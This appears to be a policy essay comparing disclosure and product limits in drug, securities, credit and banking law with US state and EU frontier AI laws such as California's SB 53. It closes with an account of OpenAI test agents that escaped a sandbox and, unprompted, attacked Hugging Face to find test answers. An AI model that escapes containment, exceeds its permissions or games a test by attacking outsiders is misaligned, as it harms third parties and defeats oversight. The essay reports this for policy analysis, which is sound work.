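A drug trial also has an endpoint, such as whether the infection clears or the kidneys fail. A general AI model has many uses, from writing a poem to helping someone break into a hospital's computers, and no single result can show that it is safe for all of them. Drug law avoids this problem by judging a product only for the uses on its label. That works fairly well because most patients want to use a medicine safely. An attacker would ignore the label on an AI model and might well be looking for the uses it warned against.

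Pesticides are a closer comparison to AI, because they have many uses and mainly threaten people other than their users. The 1972 law lets the EPA allow one use of a pesticide and forbid another, or limit a dangerous product to trained people. A regulator could similarly let a developer offer a model's riskiest abilities only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. But the EPA can measure how much of a chemical kills a fish, and there is no equally settled test for most of the AI harms that worry lawmakers.

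Any proposal to license AI models would have to deal with both problems, and may also face a third that arose with industrial chemicals. The 1976 Act gave the EPA the power to ban a chemical but left the agency to find most of the evidence. An AI regulator with the power to stop a release would be in much the same position if it had to prove the danger itself but only the developer could run the necessary tests.

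## Disclosure and product limits in consumer credit and banking

Congress replaced labels with approval for drugs, but it chose disclosure for shares and bonds, even though some states already had approval systems. In 1911, Kansas let an official forbid the sale of any security he thought unlikely to pay buyers a fair return. Other states passed their own "blue-sky laws", some equally strict, but promoters got around them by selling from another state. Ferguson (1933) of the FTC complained in *New U.S. Securities Law* that the state laws hardly impeded outside sellers and that Americans had lost billions of dollars on unsound securities sold across state lines.

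President Roosevelt wanted a national securities law, but he did not want federal officials to decide which investments were good. He told Congress that the government should make sellers tell the whole truth but do nothing that looked like a guarantee of a security's value. He explained to reporters that a company could still sell shares in a speculative gold mine if it started the venture in good faith and its statements were true.

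The Securities Act of 1933 made companies disclose the important facts about new securities before selling them to the public. It did not make them update the information after the sale (Wexler, 1975), and most investors buy securities that already exist. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 therefore required regular reports and created the SEC to enforce both laws. Kennedy (1934), the SEC's first chairman, stressed in a speech that the 1933 Act did not make the government "a judge of values". State officials could still judge the value of securities, because section 18 of the 1933 Act preserved their powers, according to *Gotterdammerung for Securities Act*. Congress took away much of that power in 1996.

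### Whether the securities laws helped investors

The economist George Stigler doubted that the new rules had helped investors. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28 with those from 1949–55. He measured each share against the whole stock market, so a share that kept pace would score 100. After one year, common shares issued before the law averaged 81.9 and those issued after it 81.6, so buyers in both periods had lost almost a fifth relative to the market.

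The later shares did better in the third and fourth years, which Stigler attributed mainly to companies that had sold shares in 1928, just before the crash. Their results also varied much less, which Stigler thought was because the SEC had kept new companies out of the market. Two of his critics, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, replied that investors who know more at the start get fewer surprises, and that they may avoid very risky shares once they can see the risk. The legal scholar Seligman, who defends mandatory disclosure, adds that Stigler's published figures contained many errors. In Friend and Herman's corrected version the later shares did better in all five years, and in Stigler's own in four, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. A depression and a world war separated the two periods, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of the law.

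Later researchers found better comparisons. Binz and Graham, in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, studied companies that had published accounts before 1934 but left out their sales, which the 1934 Act made them report. After the Act, these companies' share prices responded more than twice as strongly to earnings news, while the response barely changed at companies that had always reported sales. Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, found that share prices also became steadier after the Act, especially at companies that had disclosed poorly before it. Similar companies' accounts also became easier to compare, according to *Financial Reporting Effects of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act*.

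In 1964, Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) estimated that shares in the most affected companies outperformed shares in unaffected companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent between the law's proposal and the date it took effect. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of company insiders, but investors evidently valued the information.

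Securities disclosure works better than most disclosure because outside auditors check the accounts, investors can sue over false statements, and many of the readers are professionals who compare hundreds of companies and have large sums at stake. Other investors benefit without reading anything. If analysts conclude from a company's accounts that its $10 shares are worth only $8, they sell until the price falls, and a retired teacher who buys the next day pays about $8. A few careful readers can protect everyone because they can trade enough to move the price. The one or two software shoppers in every thousand who opened the licence had no such influence.

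That price reflects only what matters to shareholders. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that the 1964 rules made managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value. This is good for investors but could be bad for outsiders, because it gives managers less reason to buy a safeguard that costs shareholders $40 million and mostly benefits other people.

### Loans that borrowers could not compare

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 required lenders to disclose the interest rate on household credit in one standard form, the annual percentage rate, so that borrowers could compare offers. Before the Act, lenders had often quoted interest in ways that understated it. For example, someone who borrowed $1,000 for a year at "6 percent" might repay $1,060 in twelve equal installments. Because the borrower owed, on average, only about half of the $1,000 over the year, the true annual rate was about 10.9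 percent.

Home loans later became too complicated for one number to describe. In 2007, the FTC economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo showed 819 recent mortgage customers the disclosure forms then in use. Half could not correctly identify the loan amount, and two-thirds did not notice a penalty for refinancing early. Under test conditions, a redesigned form raised the average share of correct answers from 61 to 80 percent.

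That same year Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, argued in the essay *Unsafe at Any Rate* that better disclosure forms were not enough. She wrote that a shop could not sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but a lender could sell a mortgage with the same chance of putting the family on the street. She proposed a federal commission to set safety rules for loans, like the one that already existed for appliances. Congress created a similar agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in 2010.

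The comparison is imperfect because a toaster that catches fire is bad for everyone who buys it, whereas a loan with low early payments may ruin one family and suit another whose income is about to rise. A ban protects the first family but denies the second a loan that suits it. Lenders can also respond to a limit on one charge by raising another, and a law on credit cards let economists measure how much they do this.

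### One law with both methods

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 amended the Truth in Lending Act to restrict fees and require a new disclosure on monthly statements. From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed in advance to such fees. From August 2010, it could generally charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if the customer had another recent late payment. Statements had to show how long repayment would take and what it would cost if the customer paid only the minimum, and what monthly payment would clear the debt in 36 months.

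Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured both parts with data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which made a good comparison group because they were otherwise very similar. The same bank divisions usually issued both, and for both, the bank checked the owner's personal credit score and could pursue the owner's personal assets. Fees on the two had also moved together before the Act.

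Fees for exceeding the credit limit fell almost to zero on consumer cards but did not drop in the same way on business cards. Banks still let many customers exceed their limits but stopped charging for it. Among customers with credit scores below 660, total fees fell by 5.3 percent of the amount borrowed, or about $58 per account per year. Across all customers, they fell by 1.6 percent of the amount borrowed, or $11.9 billion a year on the $744 billion that Americans owed on credit cards.

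The disclosure had a much smaller effect. Before the Act, 5.3 percent of customers with a balance made payments close to the 36-month amount, and the new statements raised the share by 0.4 percentage points. It was not clear whether the customers who switched had previously paid less or more. To find the largest possible saving, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that all of them had been paying nothing. On that assumption, each would save $24 a year in interest, and customers nationwide would save at most $57 million. The fee limits saved customers at least 200 times as much.

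The two parts had different aims, so the ratio should not count as a general measure of how disclosure compares with limits. Many customers also bank online and rarely open the full statement, so a more visible disclosure might have done better. The $11.9 billion was mostly a transfer from banks to their customers rather than a gain to society. But Congress wanted both parts to make borrowing cheaper, and only the limits made much difference.

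Much of the saving came from changing what happened to customers who did nothing. Previously, they paid a fee for exceeding their limit even if they had ignored the small print. The new rules allowed the fee only if the customer chose it, so people no longer had to read anything to avoid it.

Critics of the Act had predicted that banks would recover the lost fees through higher interest. In economic theory, a cut in one charge should lead to a rise in another if competition already keeps banks' profits to a minimum, or if customers take every charge into account. Agarwal and colleagues found no rise in interest or other fees, and no cut in credit limits. Their best estimate was that banks recovered nothing through interest on accounts with low credit scores, where most of the change occurred.

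These tests leave some doubt. They rule out only that banks recovered more than 61 percent of the lost fees, the figures for new accounts were too noisy to rule out a meaningful fall, and the data end less than two years after the limits took effect. The comparison would also have missed any rise in interest that banks applied to business and consumer cards alike. But even if banks had recovered 61 percent of the lost fees on every account, customers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year, some 80 times the largest possible saving from the disclosure.

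### Borrowers who already knew the cost

ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, similarly described disclosure as "necessary, but not sufficient" and argued that governments should stop treating it as the default way to protect consumers.

A regulator can mistake public recall of a warning for evidence that it works. Lenders in the Netherlands must include the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" in their advertisements. In 2009, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, declared the warning a success because more than 80 percent of the population could recite it. In 2016, the AFM tested the warning's effect on behavior and found that it had no short-term influence on whether people clicked on advertisements, how they browsed or what loan they asked for.

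In Australia, lenders must warn customers that small short-term loans are expensive and that alternatives exist. Researchers interviewed 30 people, 20 of whom had taken out such loans, and most already understood the cost. The borrowers took the loans because they urgently needed money and had few other choices. One said that without the loan they would be homeless. These borrowers could see the danger but could not easily avoid it, so warning them about it did little.

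Some disclosures made matters worse. ASIC and AFM cite a study by Keys and Wang of the repayment disclosures that the US CARD Act required. Some customers who had been paying their bills in full started to pay less after they saw the monthly payment that would clear their balance in 36 months, perhaps because they took it as a recommendation. Other versions of the disclosure increased payments, in one case by $24 a month.

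The report also gives some support to Roosevelt's fear that buyers would mistake official approval for a guarantee. The AFM approves the prospectus for a new investment after checking that it is clear, complete and consistent, but does not check whether the information is correct. In 2016, 43 percent of Dutch retail investors thought it did.

ASIC and the AFM chose their cases to show what goes wrong, and they accept that findings from one product may not apply to another. ASIC also had a stake in the argument, because Australia had given it new powers to restrict harmful products six months earlier. Both regulators still want disclosure, because journalists and competitors use it to compare firms and customers can rely on the documents in a dispute.

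For mortgages, the United States did more than require warnings. Under a rule that took effect in 2014, a lender must check a borrower's income or assets and reasonably conclude that the borrower can repay. Lenders get legal protection if they avoid certain features, such as payments so low that the debt grows. DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon studied large loans just above and below a threshold in the rule. They estimated that it eliminated 15 percent of the affected loans and raised interest on the rest by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. But they thought it would have reduced defaults only slightly if it had applied before the 2008 crisis. A limit can change what lenders do and still fail to prevent most of the harm, and some of the people it turns away might have repaid.

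### When a bank's failure hurts strangers

The rules on credit cards and mortgages mainly protect the borrower, but a bank that fails also hurts people who never dealt with it. It may have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks. Those banks then lend less, and a factory that cannot borrow lays off workers. Unemployment in the United States rose from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, and most people who lost their jobs had never heard of the securities that caused the crisis.

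The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, recommends rules for this kind of risk. Its main tool is a minimum level of capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital cannot repay everyone it owes if its assets lose 4 percent of their value. With $10 billion of capital, it would still have $6 billion left after the same loss.

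A capital rule, like Shavell's minimum asset requirement, also raises the returned share, s, because the owners have more of their own money to lose.

In 2004, the Basel Committee made disclosure the third "pillar" of its banking rules, alongside minimum capital and review by supervisors. It expected that if banks published their risks, investors would charge the riskier ones more for funding. But many of a bank's lenders have little reason to care about its risks, because government insurance covers ordinary depositors and large creditors may expect the government to rescue a big bank. A factory worker who could lose their job if the bank failed may care a great deal, but has no money in the bank to withdraw.

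Both methods did badly in 2008. Five days before it went bankrupt that September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported capital of about 11 percent of its risk-adjusted assets. The Basel minimum for that type of capital was 4 percent. A court-appointed examiner found that Lehman had also made its debts look smaller by recording short-term loans as sales, which moved about $50 billion of assets off its books at the end of one quarter. Its accounts misled investors who read them, and the official ratio misled anyone who used it to judge the bank's safety.

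The crisis was not a fair trial of the third pillar, because it was new in Europe and American banks had not yet adopted it. The crisis also did not show that capital is useless, because the minimum was low and banks could count many risky assets as nearly safe. In response, the committee raised the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital from 2 percent of risk-adjusted assets to 4.5 percent, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. It also added a simpler limit that ignores the risk adjustments. Banks complained that these changes would make loans more expensive, and the committee's 2010 study estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would raise loan rates by about 0.13 percentage points, or about $260 a year on a $200,000 loan.

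Disclosure was more useful when officials combined it with a demand for capital. In 2009, the Federal Reserve estimated how the 19 largest US bank holding companies would fare in a deeper recession and published the results for each. It told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and the government promised to supply the money if investors would not. Investors learned which banks were weak and that those banks would get more capital.

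Without such a plan, a reader's response can harm others. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for 2022 showed that some of its bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, almost as much as all its capital. Few depositors reacted until March 8, 2023, when the bank announced a loss and a plan to sell shares. They withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Each depositor had a good reason to leave, but together they caused the bank to fail and frightened customers of other banks.

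### AI risks in securities filings

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that public companies describe each year how they manage AI, who is responsible and which outside suppliers they depend on. Companies would also have to report serious AI incidents promptly on Form 8-K, which gives investors important news between regular reports. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 SEC rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is important enough to disclose.

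Strauss and colleagues argue that investors currently learn too little. They collected 7,856 of these filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and used an AI model to classify those with enough text. About two-thirds were positive and 18 percent negative. This fits their view that companies prefer to announce good news, but it does not show that companies hid anything, since partnership deals are much more common than serious failures.

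The proposal has practical advantages. The SEC already has staff, deadlines and penalties, and companies already have lawyers and auditors who prepare filings. A false statement could lead to an expensive lawsuit. One obstacle has shrunk since Strauss and colleagues wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private then, so they did not have to file regular reports, but in 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

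The main difficulty is the test for what to report. Under securities law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would affect the company. Strauss and colleagues cite examples such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service. These events cost the company money, so investors want to know about them.

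Events that hurt other people can look quite different. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces three risks in a year. It is certain to have an outage. Attackers are certain to use its model to steal hospital records, but nobody will trace the thefts to the model. There is also a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that bankrupts the company and costs everyone else $1 trillion.

| Risk | Expected loss to the developer's investors | Expected loss to others |
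|---|---|---|
| Outage | $400 million | $50 million |
| Untraced thefts of hospital records | $0 | $2 billion |
| Catastrophe | $50 million | $1 billion |

These invented figures show how the two rankings can differ. Investors would worry most about the outage and least about the thefts, while for everyone else the order is reversed. A filing could be accurate and complete by the investors' standard and still omit the largest harm. It would probably mention the catastrophe in some form, because the catastrophe could destroy the company, but investors would weigh it by the $50 billion they could lose rather than the $1 trillion.

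Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, deliberately exclude part of this problem. They distinguish a story about runaway superintelligence from one about commercial pressure, and think only the second belongs in corporate filings. They accept that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk. But commercial pressure can also lead a developer to skimp on protection against catastrophe, so the two stories are harder to separate than Strauss and O'Reilly suggest.

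Defenders of the proposal could reply that many investors own shares in more than one company. A pension fund with shares in hospitals, banks and power companies would lose far more from a catastrophe than its stake in the developer, so it might press the developer to be careful, and such funds are large enough to have influence. But they would still have no financial reason to try to prevent harm that never affects share prices, such as the exposure of a patient's medical history.

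Congress could also require companies to disclose specific safety facts whether or not they are material, as it did for mines. A similar rule could make AI developers list serious misuse of their models and safety tests that the models failed. But mines also have inspectors, who issue the citations that mine operators must report and can order workers out of a dangerous area. An AI developer would have to find and count the incidents itself, and investors could not order it to withdraw the model.

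## What the frontier AI disclosure laws require

Three American states have passed laws that make developers of the most capable AI models find, describe and report some of their own risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use most of its wording, and both start to apply in January 2027.

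### Who must publish what

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The count includes any later training that modifies an existing model. The strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

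A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

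A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Every report must include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may publish the report with the model, so the law does not guarantee anyone time to read it before release.

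A company does not need to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could threaten security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

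### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

Most of these duties depend on two definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

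- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property.

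A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

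A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

These definitions leave out a lot of serious harm. Suppose an attacker directs a model to steal patients' records from a hospital. A human is supervising the attack, and the loss is probably far below $1 billion, so the theft is neither a catastrophe nor a reportable incident. A hundred separate thefts costing $20 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold.

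Three of the four kinds of incident also count only once someone has been harmed. A thief could copy the weights of a company's best model, and the company would not have to report it until someone was hurt. Only reports of the fourth kind can warn officials before any harm occurs, and that kind is narrowly defined. OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to, and state officials decided that even this attack fell below the reporting threshold.

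### Safety rules that developers write themselves

SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be, and it gives no official the power to block a release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a survey of the state's laws in mid-November, concludes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

But SB 53 does contain one conduct rule, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus until a particular safeguard passes a test. If the developer releases such a model anyway, it breaks the law. However, the developer decides what to promise and can change its promises later. The rule may even discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break.

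The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, a firm declined to buy a $40 million safeguard because its customers would pay only $8 million for it. If the firm had promised the safeguard in its framework, even a $1 million penalty that was certain to be imposed would raise the value of buying it to only $9 million. Repeated violations could cost much more, and so could the bad publicity. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under this section if it doesn't.

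SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against some employees who report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

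The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments.

### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

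California came close to enacting a stronger law in 2024, when both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have banned the release of some models and created a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026).

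Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers were hypothetical. Critics of the shutdown requirement called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection could be made to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models.

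Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the group's advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill became weaker again after lobbying by technology companies, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

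Newsom has since moved back toward the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, are not yet law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

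### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original text would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced that text with one close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

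The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can require them to disclose more. A large developer must also file a statement with this office before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not the model's safety, so filing it is not a form of approval before sale.

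Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The text that the state Senate passed requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

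These audits will make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, but the auditor checks compliance with the law, which does not require the framework to be adequate. A developer could pass by following a weak framework.

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

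| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025 |
| **Which developers** | Over 10²⁶ calculations; for most duties, also over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
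| **Usual deadline for them** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Duties beyond disclosure** | Follow its own framework; no retaliation against covered employees | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework; yearly audit; no retaliation against covered employees | Test models, reduce systemic risks and secure the models |

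For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, a power that none of the three state laws grants. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail, so developers still decide much for themselves.

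### The argument for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives the fullest defense of the Californian approach. Ziosi wrote it with a group that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Defenders of SB 53 argue first that developers hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence for those safeguards. Stanford Law School objects that the law secures only a "disclosure of intentions", when safety requires demonstrated results. Defenders can reply that a developer must carry out the intentions it publishes, and that anyone can compare one company's framework with another's. This partly answers the objection,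 but developers' expertise does not justify letting them also decide how much risk is acceptable. The 1938 drug law let officials refuse a drug even though drug companies knew their products best.

Defenders also argue that detailed rules go out of date quickly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers warn that acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, but accept that waiting could expose people to serious harm.

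Disclosure rules also go out of date. SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when an AI system attacked another company in a way that the law's definition of an incident did not cover. Newsom's office replied to critics that the law "was designed to be updated", and it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year. But that review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not those of a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The legislature would also have to pass any change.

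An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general write rules, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York gave its new office a similar power, so a law can be flexible without letting developers decide its substance. A conduct rule can also avoid listing technical details by requiring adequate tests and letting officials update what counts as adequate.

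The third part of the argument is that disclosure now will produce evidence for better rules later. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) praised SB 53 for this reason in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Their view has some historical support, since the first Toxics Release Inventory helped Congress pass stricter limits on air pollution. One objection is that evidence from disasters comes too late for the victims. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original bill, told Mission Local that national security officials plan for attacks before they happen.

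A more practical problem is that lawmakers learn only about events that the law makes developers report, and SB 53 leaves out most near misses. California's recommendations of November 2026 proposed stricter rules within 14 months of the law, but that doesn't prove the law worked as planned. The governor's office linked the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments. The public learned about the best-known incidents mainly from the companies themselves, the firm that was attacked and outside investigators whom OpenAI let in, rather than from reports under SB 53. Disclosure did build the case for stronger rules, but much of it was voluntary.

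The last claim is that officials can check what developers tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this argument, since it does not require audits or give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect developers, and the office receives only summaries of their internal assessments. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

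Defenders of SB 53 can point out that the attorney general can still investigate, as he began to do after the Hugging Face attack, and that redacted information will still exist when he asks for it. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers call the law a first step and accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois's audits and California's newer laws on AI auditors would also help. These are good reasons to improve the law, but they also imply that, for now, California relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they disclose.

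### Who receives the disclosures

SB 53 creates several kinds of disclosure for different readers.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Who is likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, online | Researchers, journalists, rival developers and the attorney general |
| Report when a model is released | The public, online | Business customers and researchers |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | State officials |
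| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | State officials |
| Notice of imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority | Emergency services |
| Employee's report of a danger or violation | Attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | Investigators |
| Yearly summary of incidents | Legislature and governor | Lawmakers |

People whom a model might injure can read the framework and the release report online, but they cannot learn from either document that they are in danger or how to avoid it, so their safety depends on how other readers respond.

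SB 53 also weakens the public pressure that worked on chemical companies. The yearly summary, which begins in January 2027, must report incidents in aggregate and leave out developers' names, so journalists cannot use it to rank developers and investors cannot use it to tell which company to avoid. The state has a reason for secrecy, because a detailed incident report could show an attacker how to repeat the attack, but a count of incidents for each company would reveal much less.

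The notice of imminent danger comes closest to protecting victims directly, because the police could warn people or move them to safety. The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell victims after an incident. California already requires companies to disclose data breaches, so a hospital that loses its patients' records generally has to tell the patients. But if an AI model stole the records and its developer finds out, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the patients or the hospital.

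## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps.) The test measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and, although nobody had told them to, attacked Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

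Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was an outsider, like a pedestrian hit by a pizza van. But it was unusually well equipped, with security staff and a close knowledge of AI, so disclosure should have protected it if it could protect anyone from this kind of harm.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. Hugging Face's account comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

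| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team inside OpenAI saw some of it |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents overloaded an internal service; OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests | Security staff knew that agents had taken over the service, but their leaders missed the wider significance |
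| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 13 to 16 | Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| July 19 to 20 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and contact Hugging Face | Both companies |
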